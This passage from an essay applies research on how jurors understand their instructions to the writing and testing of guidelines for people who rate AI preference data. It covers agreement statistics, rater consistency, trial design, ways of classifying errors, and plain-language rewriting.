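| Reasonable doubt, application | 38 | 40 | 34 |
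| Limiting instruction, comprehension | 52.0 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| Limiting instruction, application | 55 | 56 | 44 |
| Jurors' duties, comprehension | 27.5 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| All comprehension items | 35.6 | 34.7 | 29.6 |
| All application items | 42 | 46 | 40 |

The full set of instructions reduced comprehension errors by six percentage points, or about two questions in 30. (Diamond and colleagues' article mislabels these error rates as accuracy rates, which makes the students' comprehension look much worse than it was.) The overall improvement in comprehension was statistically significant, but the full set made no significant difference to application compared with no instructions.

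Oddly, students who heard only the general instruction agreed less strongly with the correct answers to the intent stories than students who heard nothing. They averaged 0.39 against 0.80 on the scale from −3 to +3, a statistically significant difference. Students who also heard the definition of intent averaged 0.60, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. So there is no clear evidence that the definition helped or hurt students' ability to apply the concept. Severance and Loftus don't explain why the general instruction would have made students do worse, and the drop may be a fluke.

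The two kinds of test also gave different results about which specific instructions worked. The limiting instruction left comprehension errors at 52% but reduced application errors from 55% to 44%. The reasonable-doubt instruction improved comprehension compared with general instructions alone, but didn't reliably change application. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the limiting instruction didn't work, although people who heard it made better decisions.

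The experiment had 72 students in each group, so it could easily have missed small benefits. Severance and Loftus note that this was a particular problem for the limiting instruction, because they had only five comprehension items on it. The students were probably better educated than the average juror, so real jurors might have learned even less. The researchers later tested revised instructions and got better results.

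### Why agreement does not show comprehension

Developers of AI models rarely test raters in this way. They usually measure agreement, which is easier because nobody has to decide on the right answer. But people can agree on a misreading. In *Hoffman v. Deck Masters*, a 1983 Texas case that Steele and Thornburg describe, eight jurors swore after the trial that they had misunderstood the instructions on damages. The court let the verdict stand because a shared misunderstanding, unlike a clerical error in recording the verdict, was not grounds for a new trial. Measuring those jurors' agreement would have made the instructions seem to work well.

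For two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters each choose the left-hand response half the time, pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 90% of pairs, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, which most researchers would consider good.

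Suppose Ana and Ben rate 100 pairs under the invented rule. In 80 pairs, neither response has a serious flaw. In the other 20, the critical pairs, the more helpful response contains a material error, so the rule requires raters to choose the less helpful one. Ana and Ben both mistakenly think accuracy is one quality to weigh among several. They agree on 72 of the 80 ordinary pairs. On the critical pairs, they both choose the wrong response 18 times and disagree twice. Their kappa is 0.8, but each has applied the rule correctly to only one of the 20 critical pairs.

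A third rater, Carla, understands the rule and gets all 20 critical pairs right. If she agrees with Ana on 72 of the ordinary pairs, they agree on 73 pairs in total, and their kappa is only 0.46. The same is true of Carla and Ben. A developer who removes raters for low agreement would remove the only rater who understood the guideline.

In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers started from the same one-line definitions and each wrote a guideline for scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The members of each pair scored 50 replies separately, compared scores, and discussed their differences for up to half an hour. Two of the pairs then rescored the same replies in a new order until their agreement reached an average kappa of 0.7, and repeated the process with new replies. The other four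 pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none of them reached 0.7.

The raters within each of the two successful pairs agreed well, but the pairs agreed less well with each other because they had settled on different definitions. One pair scored information content by how specific the reply was, while the other counted sentences and checked whether the facts were right. The pairs also disagreed about humanlikeness, where one considered grammatical errors and the other told raters to ignore whether the reply was appropriate. Either definition might suit some project, but no one could tell from a high kappa that the pair had chosen one.

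Crowdworkers then scored 400 replies under each guideline. Lee and colleagues accepted only workers whose scores on a pilot task closely matched the researchers' own. The table gives the workers' kappas.

| Guideline | Did its two authors reach 0.7? | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Group 2 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
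| Group 3 | No | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Group 4 | No | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Group 5 | No | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Group 6 | No | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Group 1's authors reached the target, but workers who used their guideline agreed least on average. Workers agreed most when they used the guideline from Group 4, whose authors had missed the target. Six guidelines are too few to establish a pattern, but there may be a simple explanation. Two people who repeatedly discuss the same 50 replies develop a shared understanding, and some of it never gets into the text. Drafters should therefore test a guideline on people who didn't help write it.

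Lee and colleagues also mention SummEval, a project in which crowdworkers and experts rated machine-written summaries. Members of each group agreed reasonably well with one another, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Seven of the ten calculated agreement between raters. Several said high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they felt they had to report agreement so that outsiders would accept their data. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers should be doing.

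Low agreement can also have several causes, and replacing the raters won't fix it if the problem is the guideline. Harvey and colleagues distinguish among careless mistakes, gaps in the guideline, items that lack the information needed for a decision, and questions that depend on personal values. They also cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as mistakes and refused to pay for them.

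### Raters who disagree with themselves

Showing raters the same item twice can help narrow down why they disagree. A rater who gives different answers on different days may be careless or may have no settled view. If two raters each repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, they probably have different values or read the guideline differently. Researchers rarely run this check. When Harvey and colleagues asked one interviewee about it, the interviewee replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done." They also cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, which found 56 that reported such a check.

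Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before combining their answers. They propose four tests of consistency:

- over time, when a rater sees the same item again
- across wordings, when two items mean the same thing
- across orders of presentation
- across different items that involve the same value

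They then looked for repeated or similar items in two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases, though the paired prompts were less alike than the items in PRISM.

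For example, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in their technical phrasing.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same response. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, four to apparent misunderstandings of the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These counts are somewhat uncertain because the researchers inferred the rater's state of mind largely from the subject. They assumed that a greeting contains nothing to have an opinion about, so they counted an inconsistent score for a greeting as no opinion.

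The problem may also be smaller when people compare responses than when they score them. Someone who gives a response 60 one day and 80 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still prefer that response to the same alternative both times. Neither dataset can show whether this happens, because the analysis covers scores rather than choices between two responses.

The inconsistency affected the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters make the data more permissive. But the scale may explain part of the link, because a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent and will look both reliable and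 strict. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Consistency tests also miss some misunderstandings, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If both stick to their readings, both pass every test. Ana and Ben would also pass, because they would misapply the invented rule in the same way next week. To detect their mistake, the developer needs items with known answers.

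### A trial of two guidelines

The jury experiments suggest how a developer could compare two versions of a guideline before using either. There seems to be no published trial of this kind on preference raters. The closest is the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but it measured agreement, so it can't show how many raters understood the criteria.

Suppose the developer wants to compare the invented rule with this version:

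> If one response is materially less safe or less accurate than the other, choose the other one. Otherwise, choose the more helpful response.

The developer randomly assigns raters to three groups. One group gets the original rule, one gets the new version, and one gets no guideline beyond "choose the better response". All three groups judge the same pairs of responses, in random order and with the left and right positions shuffled. Raters should be able to keep their instructions open, as they would at work, or the trial will partly measure memory.

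Choosing the pairs takes most of the effort. At least two people who know the policy should label each candidate pair separately, and the trial should use only the pairs they agree on. The pairs also need to resemble those in real work, because some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that unrepresentative check items systematically miss problems. The trial must exclude pairs in which one response is less safe and the other less accurate, because the new version contains contradictory instructions for them.

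In half the pairs, the critical ones, the more helpful response should have a material flaw. In the other half, it should have only a trivial flaw, such as a wrong publication year. Raters who ignore the condition about safety and accuracy will fail the critical pairs and pass the rest. Raters who reject any response with a flaw, however small, will do the opposite. Both groups would score 50% overall, so the developer should report the two halves separately.

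In a pilot, the group without a guideline shows which critical pairs are too easy. If most people already choose the accurate response because they like it better, the pair can't be used to test whether raters understood the rule. In the trial, this group provides the baseline. Suppose raters with the original rule get 60% of the critical pairs right. If raters without a guideline get 59%, the original rule had almost no effect. If they get 30%, it had a large effect.

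A few comprehension questions can follow the comparisons, because asking them first might teach raters the rule. The developer also has to consider that some remote raters will paste the questions into a chatbot, a problem two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had run into.

#### How many raters?

Suppose each rater judges a single critical pair, and the developer wants to detect a rise from 60% correct with the original rule to 70% with the new version. The usual formula for the number of raters in each group is

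n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 356 raters per group. Smaller improvements are much more expensive to detect. A rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 raters per group.

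It would be wasteful to recruit people for one judgment each, so each rater would normally judge several critical pairs. But 356 answers from 18 people are worth less than 356 answers from 356 people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges m critical pairs, the number of raters needed per group becomes

356 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar one rater's answers are to one another. It is 0 if a rater who gets one pair right is no more likely than anyone else in the group to get the next one right, and 1 if each rater gets all the pairs right or all of them wrong.

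| Critical pairs per rater | Raters per group if ρ = 0.2 | Raters per group if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 |
| 5 | 129 | 214 |
| 10 | 100 | 196 |
| 20 | 86 | 187 |
| 50 | 77 | 182 |

Most of the reduction in the number of raters comes from the first five or ten pairs. With a ρ of 0.5, the developer would need at least 178 raters even with an unlimited number of pairs. A high ρ is quite likely, since a person who has misread the rule will probably get most of the critical pairs wrong. The developer can estimate ρ from the pilot. The final analysis also has to allow for ρ, because treating 2,000 answers from 100 raters as independent would make chance differences look real.

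These numbers are for one comparison, between the two versions of the rule. The developer should name that as the main comparison in advance. Testing every pair of groups and every type of item and reporting whichever difference looks best would produce false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

#### Checking the labels

A better comprehension score doesn't guarantee better data. In Severance and Loftus's experiment, instructions improved comprehension a little but had no significant effect on verdicts. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Kerr and colleagues varied how strictly reasonable doubt was defined for mock jurors, and conviction rates differed by more than 26 percentage points. So wording can have a large effect on decisions, but a comprehension test doesn't measure the size of that effect.

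The developer should therefore also have the groups with guidelines rate a sample of ordinary work and compare the labels. The overall averages will probably look almost identical. If 5% of ordinary pairs are critical, a rise from 60% to 70% correct on those pairs changes only one label in 200. The effect on a reward model is larger. By the formula for paired comparisons, the fitted lead of the correct response on the critical pairs would roughly double, from 0.41 to 0.85. To see the difference in the labels, the developer has to compare the groups on the critical pairs alone.

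The ordinary sample can also reveal side effects, such as raters with the new version rejecting good responses over trivial errors or taking twice as long over each pair. Because raters use a guideline for weeks, the critical pairs are worth repeating after a few hundred comparisons. By then, practice may have cleared up the confusion the original rule caused, in which case the new version would matter only for new raters.

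## Finding out which kinds of mistake readers make

A trial of two guidelines shows how many raters fail the critical pairs, but not why. Suppose Ana, Dan and Eva all choose the lively answer with the wrong dose. Ana thinks enough helpfulness makes up for an error. Dan thinks an error is "material" only if it concerns the main subject of the question. Eva understands the rule but considers it silly. A definition of "materially" would help only Dan.

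Similarly, comprehension tests don't show what jurors do with their instructions in the jury room. The best evidence of that comes from the Arizona Jury Project, in which researchers filmed fifty real juries at work.

### Fifty juries on film

The Arizona Supreme Court allowed the filming to find out what happens when jurors may discuss a case during breaks in the trial. Allowing these discussions turned out to have no effect on how jurors talked about the law. Diamond and colleagues then used the recordings to study how the juries handled their instructions. The cases were ordinary civil trials in Tucson. About half were over car accidents, and the median award was $25,500.

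The jurors made 78,864 comments during their deliberations. To pick out the ones about the law, the researchers listed for each case the words and ideas that a juror would be unlikely to use without the instructions. "I don't feel like it's unreasonably dangerous" counted as a comment about the law, but "I don't think it was his fault" did not. That left 13,519 comments, about one in six.

| Comments about the law | Number | Share |
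|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10,702 | 79.2% |
| Comprehension errors | 2,169 | 16.0% |
| Resistance errors | 438 | 3.2% |
| Unclear | 210 | 1.6% |

The researchers' counting method made the jurors look rather worse. It counted every repetition of an error, but usually counted only the first mention of a topic, such as lost wages, as a comment about the law. The errors were also unevenly spread. Half the juries made 30 or fewer, while six made more than 100.

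### Four kinds of error

Diamond and colleagues sorted the comprehension errors into three kinds. Two coders separately classified the errors from eight deliberations and agreed very closely (kappa = 0.95).

| Kind of comprehension error | Number | Share | Juries that made it | Awards it clearly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 601 | 27.7% | 46 | 1 |
| Structural | 334 | 15.4% | 16 | 4 |
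| Omission | 1,234 | 56.9% | 44 | 2 |

A language error is a mistake about the meaning of a word or phrase. One jury read that a car's owner was "competent to testify" about its value and thought this meant that the owner's figure was reliable. Legally, it means only that the owner may give an opinion. But nearly half of the language errors involved no legal vocabulary. For example, one juror wanted to award money because a product was defective, missing the "and" in an instruction that it had to be defective and unreasonably dangerous.

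A structural error is a mistake about how separate parts of the instructions fit together. In one case the jury had to decide whether the defendant's conduct was "extreme and outrageous", and one instruction based the test on what an average member of the community would think. Another required a liable defendant to pay for all the harm, even if the plaintiff was unusually fragile. Several jurors combined the two and wondered whether the conduct was outrageous because this plaintiff was fragile. The fragility instruction applied only to the amount of money, but the written instructions didn't include that limit. Lawyers and judges assemble a set of instructions from separate sheets, one for each subject, and rarely explain how the sheets relate.

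An omission error happens when the instructions don't cover a point and readers decide it for themselves. A jury awarding lost wages realised that the plaintiff would have paid tax on them. One juror said "let's make it net", the others agreed, and they reduced the award. The law didn't allow this, but the instructions never mentioned tax. About 95% of the omission errors concerned damages, and most of those were about insurance or lawyers' fees, which the instructions didn't mention either.

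In a resistance error, the juror knows the rule and breaks it anyway. One juror began a comment with "I know we're not supposed to speculate but". The researchers counted an error as resistance only if the juror admitted to breaking the rule, or repeated the error after a correction from the judge or at least two other jurors. If a juror insisted that the others had misread the instruction, the researchers counted that as confusion. Only 31 comments were openly defiant. About 85% of the resistance errors concerned insurance or lawyers' fees, and none clearly changed a verdict.

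Structural errors were the rarest of the three kinds of comprehension error, but they changed four of the seven awards that the researchers could trace to a mistake. In all four cases, the plaintiff was partly to blame. Jurors in such cases should write down the plaintiff's full loss, and the court then reduces it by the plaintiff's share of the blame. For example, a plaintiff who lost $10,000 and was 20% at fault receives $8,000. The four juries raised the damages to cancel the deduction. In this example, they would have written down $12,500 so that the plaintiff received $10,000.

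These jurors may have misunderstood how the two decisions fit together, or they may have thought that an injured person should get the medical bills paid regardless. Diamond and colleagues classify the error as structural because the jurors gave no sign of knowing they were breaking a rule, but acknowledge that the jurors may have been following a theory of damages that the law doesn't recognise.

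### Why plain English would not fix most of the errors

Diamond and colleagues estimate that plain English and definitions of legal terms could remove up to a quarter of the errors. Most of the rest came from missing information. Jurors may still apply the instruction about fragile plaintiffs to the wrong question, however simply it is written. Simplifying a list of damages also doesn't tell jurors what to do about tax.

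One unusual jury inflated the share of language errors. It misread a phrase in its list of damages, kept returning to it, and made 189 of the 333 errors about technical language. Without those 189 errors, language errors would make up about 21% of comprehension errors instead of 27.7%.

A better objection to the estimate is that it may undercount language errors, because the researchers could count only what jurors said aloud. A juror who is confused by a legal term may well keep quiet, while almost everyone has something to say about insurance. The juries never mentioned a quarter of the case-specific topics that were relevant to their decisions, and nobody knows how well they understood those topics. But even if jurors voiced only half of their language errors and all of their other errors, language would account for only 43% of the total.

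The sample is also self-selected. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but every lawyer and party had to agree too, and only 22% of eligible trials ended up in the study. Lawyers who expected a messy trial may have been more likely to refuse.

### Why these juries did better than people who take tests

The 79% accuracy rate isn't directly comparable to the 45% to 65% that is common on comprehension tests, because people taking a test are all asked the same questions, while jurors choose what to talk about. A fairer comparison is with a 1989 study by Ellsworth, which Diamond and colleagues cite. Ellsworth also looked at what people said about their instructions while deliberating, but in simulated juries, and found that only 51% of the references were correct.

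Ellsworth's jurors had no written copy of the instructions, but every Arizona juror had one, and on 46 of the 50 Arizona juries at least one juror read from it aloud. Help from others probably matters too, since other jurors or the judge corrected nearly half of the comprehension errors. The Arizona cases were also fairly simple, and half involved a single claim against a single defendant. When former Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich stood trial on 24 counts, the jury got more than 100 pages of instructions and spent several days just trying to understand them.

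Education doesn't seem to explain the difference. A third of the Tucson jurors had a college degree, a smaller share than in the Illinois and Connecticut studies that Diamond and colleagues used for comparison.

Nobody has separated the effects of written copies, jurors helping each other, and simple cases. A rater who can keep the guideline open but has no one to discuss it with has only some of the Arizona jurors' advantages, so raters can't be expected to match those jurors' accuracy rate.

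### Asking raters for their reasons

The researchers could hear jurors' mistakes because jurors have to argue with each other. A rater who works alone usually leaves only a label.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, describe a misreading of this kind. They asked students to label the opinions in German restaurant reviews. For each sentence, the students had to mark whether it was positive, negative or neutral about the food, service, ambience, price or restaurant in general, and to leave out any category the sentence didn't mention. Two students marked every unmentioned category as neutral, despite written guidelines and a training video.

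The raters may have thought "neutral" meant "no opinion stated", which would be a language error. Or they may have assumed that every category needed a label, which could be an omission error if the guidelines weren't explicit about it. The labels would look the same in both cases, but the raters could have been asked one question to find out which mistake they had made.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, to catch the steady misreadings that consistency tests miss. Interviews are slow, but a developer can get much of the same information by asking raters to explain a choice in one sentence right after they make it. The developer should ask about some correct choices as well as wrong ones. If only wrong choices prompt the question, raters can infer that they made a mistake, and the developer never learns about people who choose the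 accurate response because it is shorter.

Asking readers for written reasons does not always help. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reviews earlier studies of crowd workers. In one, many workers who had to leave comments wrote unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. In another, asking workers to justify their labels did not make the labels more accurate. It therefore makes sense to ask for reasons on a small sample, pay for the extra time and have someone read them.

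A stated reason also isn't always the real one. Jurors were trying to persuade each other, whereas a rater is explaining a choice to whoever pays for the rating. A rater who ignored an error may prefer to write "both looked accurate to me".

#### A worked example

Suppose 60 raters each judge ten critical pairs under the invented rule (choose the more helpful response, provided that it is not materially less safe or accurate). They make 200 wrong choices out of 600 and give a reason for each. All the counts in this table are made up.

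| Kind of mistake | A typical reason | Wrong choices | Raters | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | "The dose is wrong, but the question was mostly about side effects, so it isn't material." | 30 | 4 | Define or replace the word |
| Structural | "B has an error, but it's so much more helpful overall." | 70 | 12 | Show which part of the rule comes first |
| Omission | "That advice was correct until last year, so I didn't count it." | 40 | 25 | Add a ruling |
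| Resistance | "I know accuracy comes first, but nobody would read A." | 10 | 2 | Explain the rule or reconsider it |
| Missed the flaw | "Both looked accurate." | 35 | 22 | More time, a way to check facts, or specialist raters |
| No usable reason | "B is better." | 15 | 9 | Ask again, in an interview if necessary |

The last two rows have no counterpart among the jury errors, and rewriting the guideline won't help raters who simply missed the flaw.

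With these counts, defining "materially" would address at most 30 of the 200 wrong choices, while stating clearly that safety and accuracy come first could address 70. A drafter who saw only the error rate might easily have worked on the definition instead.

The developer should count how many raters make each kind of mistake, as well as how many mistakes there are, because a few people can distort the totals, as one jury did in Arizona. In the made-up data, the 12 raters with the structural misreading make nearly six wrong choices each, because they apply it to pair after pair. Omission errors are spread over 25 raters, so the developer should check whether these errors cluster on particular pairs. If most of them come from three pairs with outdated advice, a single ruling on outdated advice may be enough.

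Two people who know the policy should code the reasons separately. Suppose they put 40 of 50 reasons in the same category. If both use the categories in the proportions above, they would agree on about 22% by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or about 0.74. That is decent, but the coders should still review the ten disagreements. Many would probably concern raters like Ana. One coder might say she misunderstood the phrase "provided that", a language error, while the other says she misunderstood how the two halves of the rule fit together, a structural error. The coders should write down how to handle such cases, for example by counting a reason as structural whenever the rater weighs one half of the rule against the other. Then they should try this on 50 new reasons.

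To identify resistance, the developer can borrow the strict test from Arizona. A rater counts as resisting only if they state the rule correctly and then depart from it, or repeat the mistake after a clear correction. Without that test, the developer may blame raters for being stubborn when the real problem is a confusing guideline.

### Misreading, carelessness or real disagreement

Most preference data has no recorded correct answer, so researchers have to start from disagreements between raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by the likely cause of the disagreement, and a pair could have several causes.

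| Some of the causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. Taste must explain many of them, but none of the ten categories covers raters who misread the guidelines. If the guidelines asked for short answers and one rater overlooked this, the disagreement would look like a difference in taste about length. Three of the researchers sorted the same pairs to check the categories, and their kappas were just under 0.6, so even the listed causes were not easy to tell apart.

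Other papers classify disagreement differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) groups inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as "noise", and separates them from disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experiences. This helps someone deciding which disagreements to keep, but a drafter needs to know whether to fix the guideline or the working conditions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) is more useful to the drafter because it separates problems with the task from problems with the data and differences between annotators. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recognises disagreement only when raters put two responses in the same order but grade them differently. It treats conflicts with that order as errors, even when a rater honestly prefers the other response.

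The pattern of labels can also make unclear guidelines look clear. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, then had five annotators label each item. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't causing the remaining disagreement. But an ambiguous sentence often has just two plausible readings, so it would split five annotators three to two and hardly ever produce five different labels.

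Annotators can classify some of their disagreements themselves. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and marked them as errors, as subjective, or as cases where both answers were correct. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had understood the comment differently. People may be quicker to call their own answer subjective than wrong, so an outside coder should probably check a sample.

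A forced choice can also create disagreement between raters who would accept both responses. To avoid this, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses and give a written reason. Three people judged each prompt, and on 79% of the 107 prompts, more than one response was accepted by at least two of them. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

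The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The figure therefore isn't evidence that they recognised several good answers to the same question. Finding out whether they did requires reading their reasons, and Chua and colleagues report that these often reflected coherent local or practical points of view.

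### Finding the gaps before labelling starts

Omission errors were the largest group in Arizona, and they are hard for a drafter to foresee, because nobody notices what they take for granted. Pradhan and colleagues had crowd workers look for the gaps before any labelling began. Their method has three stages:

1. Workers read the draft instructions and search for examples whose correct label is unclear. They give each one a short name.
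2. The person who wants the labels decides some of these cases.
3. The decided cases go into the instructions, and other workers do the labelling.

The test task was to answer questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" One worker submitted a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", which the researchers learned is a term for small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they realised he was the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

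Workers did better at the search when they could see what others had already found. Fourteen of their 15 examples were plausible, compared with nine of 15 from people working alone. But only five examples from the first group and four from the second were both new and likely to be useful.

The researchers then tested the effect on accuracy. They gave some questions an unexpected meaning to imitate a client whose wishes differ from what workers would assume. Nine workers labelled ten images under each version of the instructions.

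| Question, and what the client wanted | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Names of ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, including wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| A fake dog, meaning animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| A toy dog, meaning a small breed | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| A toy dog, meaning a child's toy | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |

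Decided cases helped most where the client's meaning was surprising and hardly at all where workers would have guessed it anyway. Naming a kind of case, such as "robot dog", worked better than showing a picture of one. The rulings also helped workers judge similar cases. On the question that included wolves, workers who learned that robot dogs didn't count became much better at excluding stuffed toys, which the instructions didn't mention.

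Majority voting could not have replaced the rulings. On the wolf question, workers given random examples were right on 98.6% of the clear images but only 41.7% of the ambiguous ones, where most of the nine workers chose the wrong answer.

The experiment was small, and the researchers built the test set to include many ambiguous images, including some that workers had found in the first stage. In ordinary work, where most items are clear, the overall improvement would be smaller. The task was image labelling, so the result may not carry over to preference comparisons.

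A developer could still try it cheaply on the invented rule. It might ask a few raters for pairs of answers on which two careful people could disagree about what the rule requires, and show each rater what the others have found. They might find pairs such as "wrong fact inside a joke", "advice that was right until last year" or "one answer less safe, the other less accurate". Workers could find images of ambiguous dogs with a search, but raters would have to write such pairs or pick them from a pilot batch, which takes longer.

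## Rewriting the wording

Some raters need clearer wording. Dan, who thinks an error is "material" only if it concerns the main subject of the question, would probably choose correctly if the rule used a phrase that he and the drafter understood the same way. Only 27.7% of the Arizona jurors' comprehension errors were language errors, so better wording alone can't fix the problem. But many jury researchers started with wording, and rewriting takes a developer very little effort.

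### What makes a sentence hard

In 1979 Charrow and Charrow completed a study of how people process the language of standard jury instructions. The Jury Expert (2015) calls it the first empirical study of its kind. Charrow and Charrow looked for where people's paraphrases went wrong, worked out which features of the text seemed responsible, and rewrote the instructions without them. The table illustrates the main features with examples from Randall (2019), in *How Just Is Justice?*, and from Severance and Loftus, except for the last rewrite, which is invented.

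| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passive verb | "Such evidence may be considered by you" | "You may use evidence of prior convictions" |
| Several negatives | "Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." | People often "make mistakes in what they remember." |
| Noun made from a verb | "Failure of recollection is common." | "People often forget things" |
| Rare word | "negligence must be imputed to the plaintiff" | "negligence would transfer to the plaintiff" |
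| Clause inside another clause | "The jurors after considering all of the evidence must agree on a decision" | "After considering all of the evidence the jurors must agree on a decision" |
| Long list | aware of "a fact, facts, or circumstances or results" | aware of the facts |

Passives and nouns made from verbs cause similar trouble because both can leave out who did what. "All the evidence must be considered" doesn't identify who must consider it, and "failure of recollection" omits both the person who forgets and what they forget. Readers have to work out what is missing, and listeners have to do so while the judge reads the next sentence.

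Charrow and Charrow also restored small words that drafters tend to drop, such as "which is", and moved misplaced phrases. They used "must", "should" and "may" to show what jurors had to do and what they were free to do. When an instruction made three points, they said so first and then numbered them. Elwork, Sales and Alfini, who rewrote Michigan's negligence instructions in 1977, replaced abstract words with concrete ones ("accident" for "occurrence") and avoided words with two meanings.

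Replacing a legal term with a more common word doesn't always make an instruction clearer. "Transfer" is a common word, but a juror who doesn't know what it means to impute negligence may not know what it means to transfer it either. Tiersma (2006), in *Communicating With Juries*, gives a worse example. Jurors in California death penalty cases had asked judges what "mitigation" meant. The state eventually added a definition to its instructions, but it used the phrase "extenuating circumstance", which may be just as unfamiliar to jurors.

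Familiar words can also mislead people. Tiersma reports that jurors have looked up words such as "reasonable", "motive" and "possession" in a dictionary during deliberations, although courts treat this as misconduct. A drafter who checked a guideline only for rare words would miss these, and might well miss "materially" too.

An ambiguous sentence can do more damage than a difficult one, because readers don't notice they have misread it. Severance and colleagues describe the trial of a man accused of knowingly driving a stolen car, who testified that he had been too sleepy to notice the signs that it was stolen. The judge used the statute's definition of knowledge, which included having information that "would lead a reasonable man" to believe the relevant facts. Jurors could take this to mean that the man was guilty if an ordinary person would have noticed, even if he hadn't. They convicted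 him, but the state supreme court reversed the conviction because the wording allowed that reading, which the court said was wrong.

Lawyers rarely notice that jurors may not know whether a list contains *elements*, all of which the prosecution or plaintiff must prove, or *factors*, which jurors weigh against one another. In a Missouri case that Steele and Thornburg describe, the jury couldn't tell whether the plaintiff had to prove all the elements of a claim or only some. Tiersma recommends numbering the elements and joining them with a capitalised "AND", and writing factors as questions, such as "Did the witness seem believable to you?"

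Ana makes this kind of mistake with the invented rule "choose the more helpful response, provided that it is not materially less safe or accurate." The drafter meant accuracy as a condition, but Ana treats it as a factor. She presumably knows every word in the rule, so replacing hard words alone wouldn't help her.

### The first tests

People who heard Charrow and Charrow's rewritten instructions paraphrased the key information substantially better than people who heard the originals. Elwork and colleagues' rewritten negligence instructions also improved comprehension significantly. Steele and Thornburg found that people understood less than half the content of the original instructions, and that rewriting them doubled comprehension. They say lawyers can rewrite instructions without training in linguistics.

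These results are encouraging, but the early experiments had two weaknesses. Charrow and Charrow didn't ask people to apply the instructions to a case, and when Elwork and colleagues did, they found no evidence that the clearer version helped people apply the law better. Neither team formally checked that the new text still stated the law correctly, so an instruction that clearly explained the wrong rule might have scored well.

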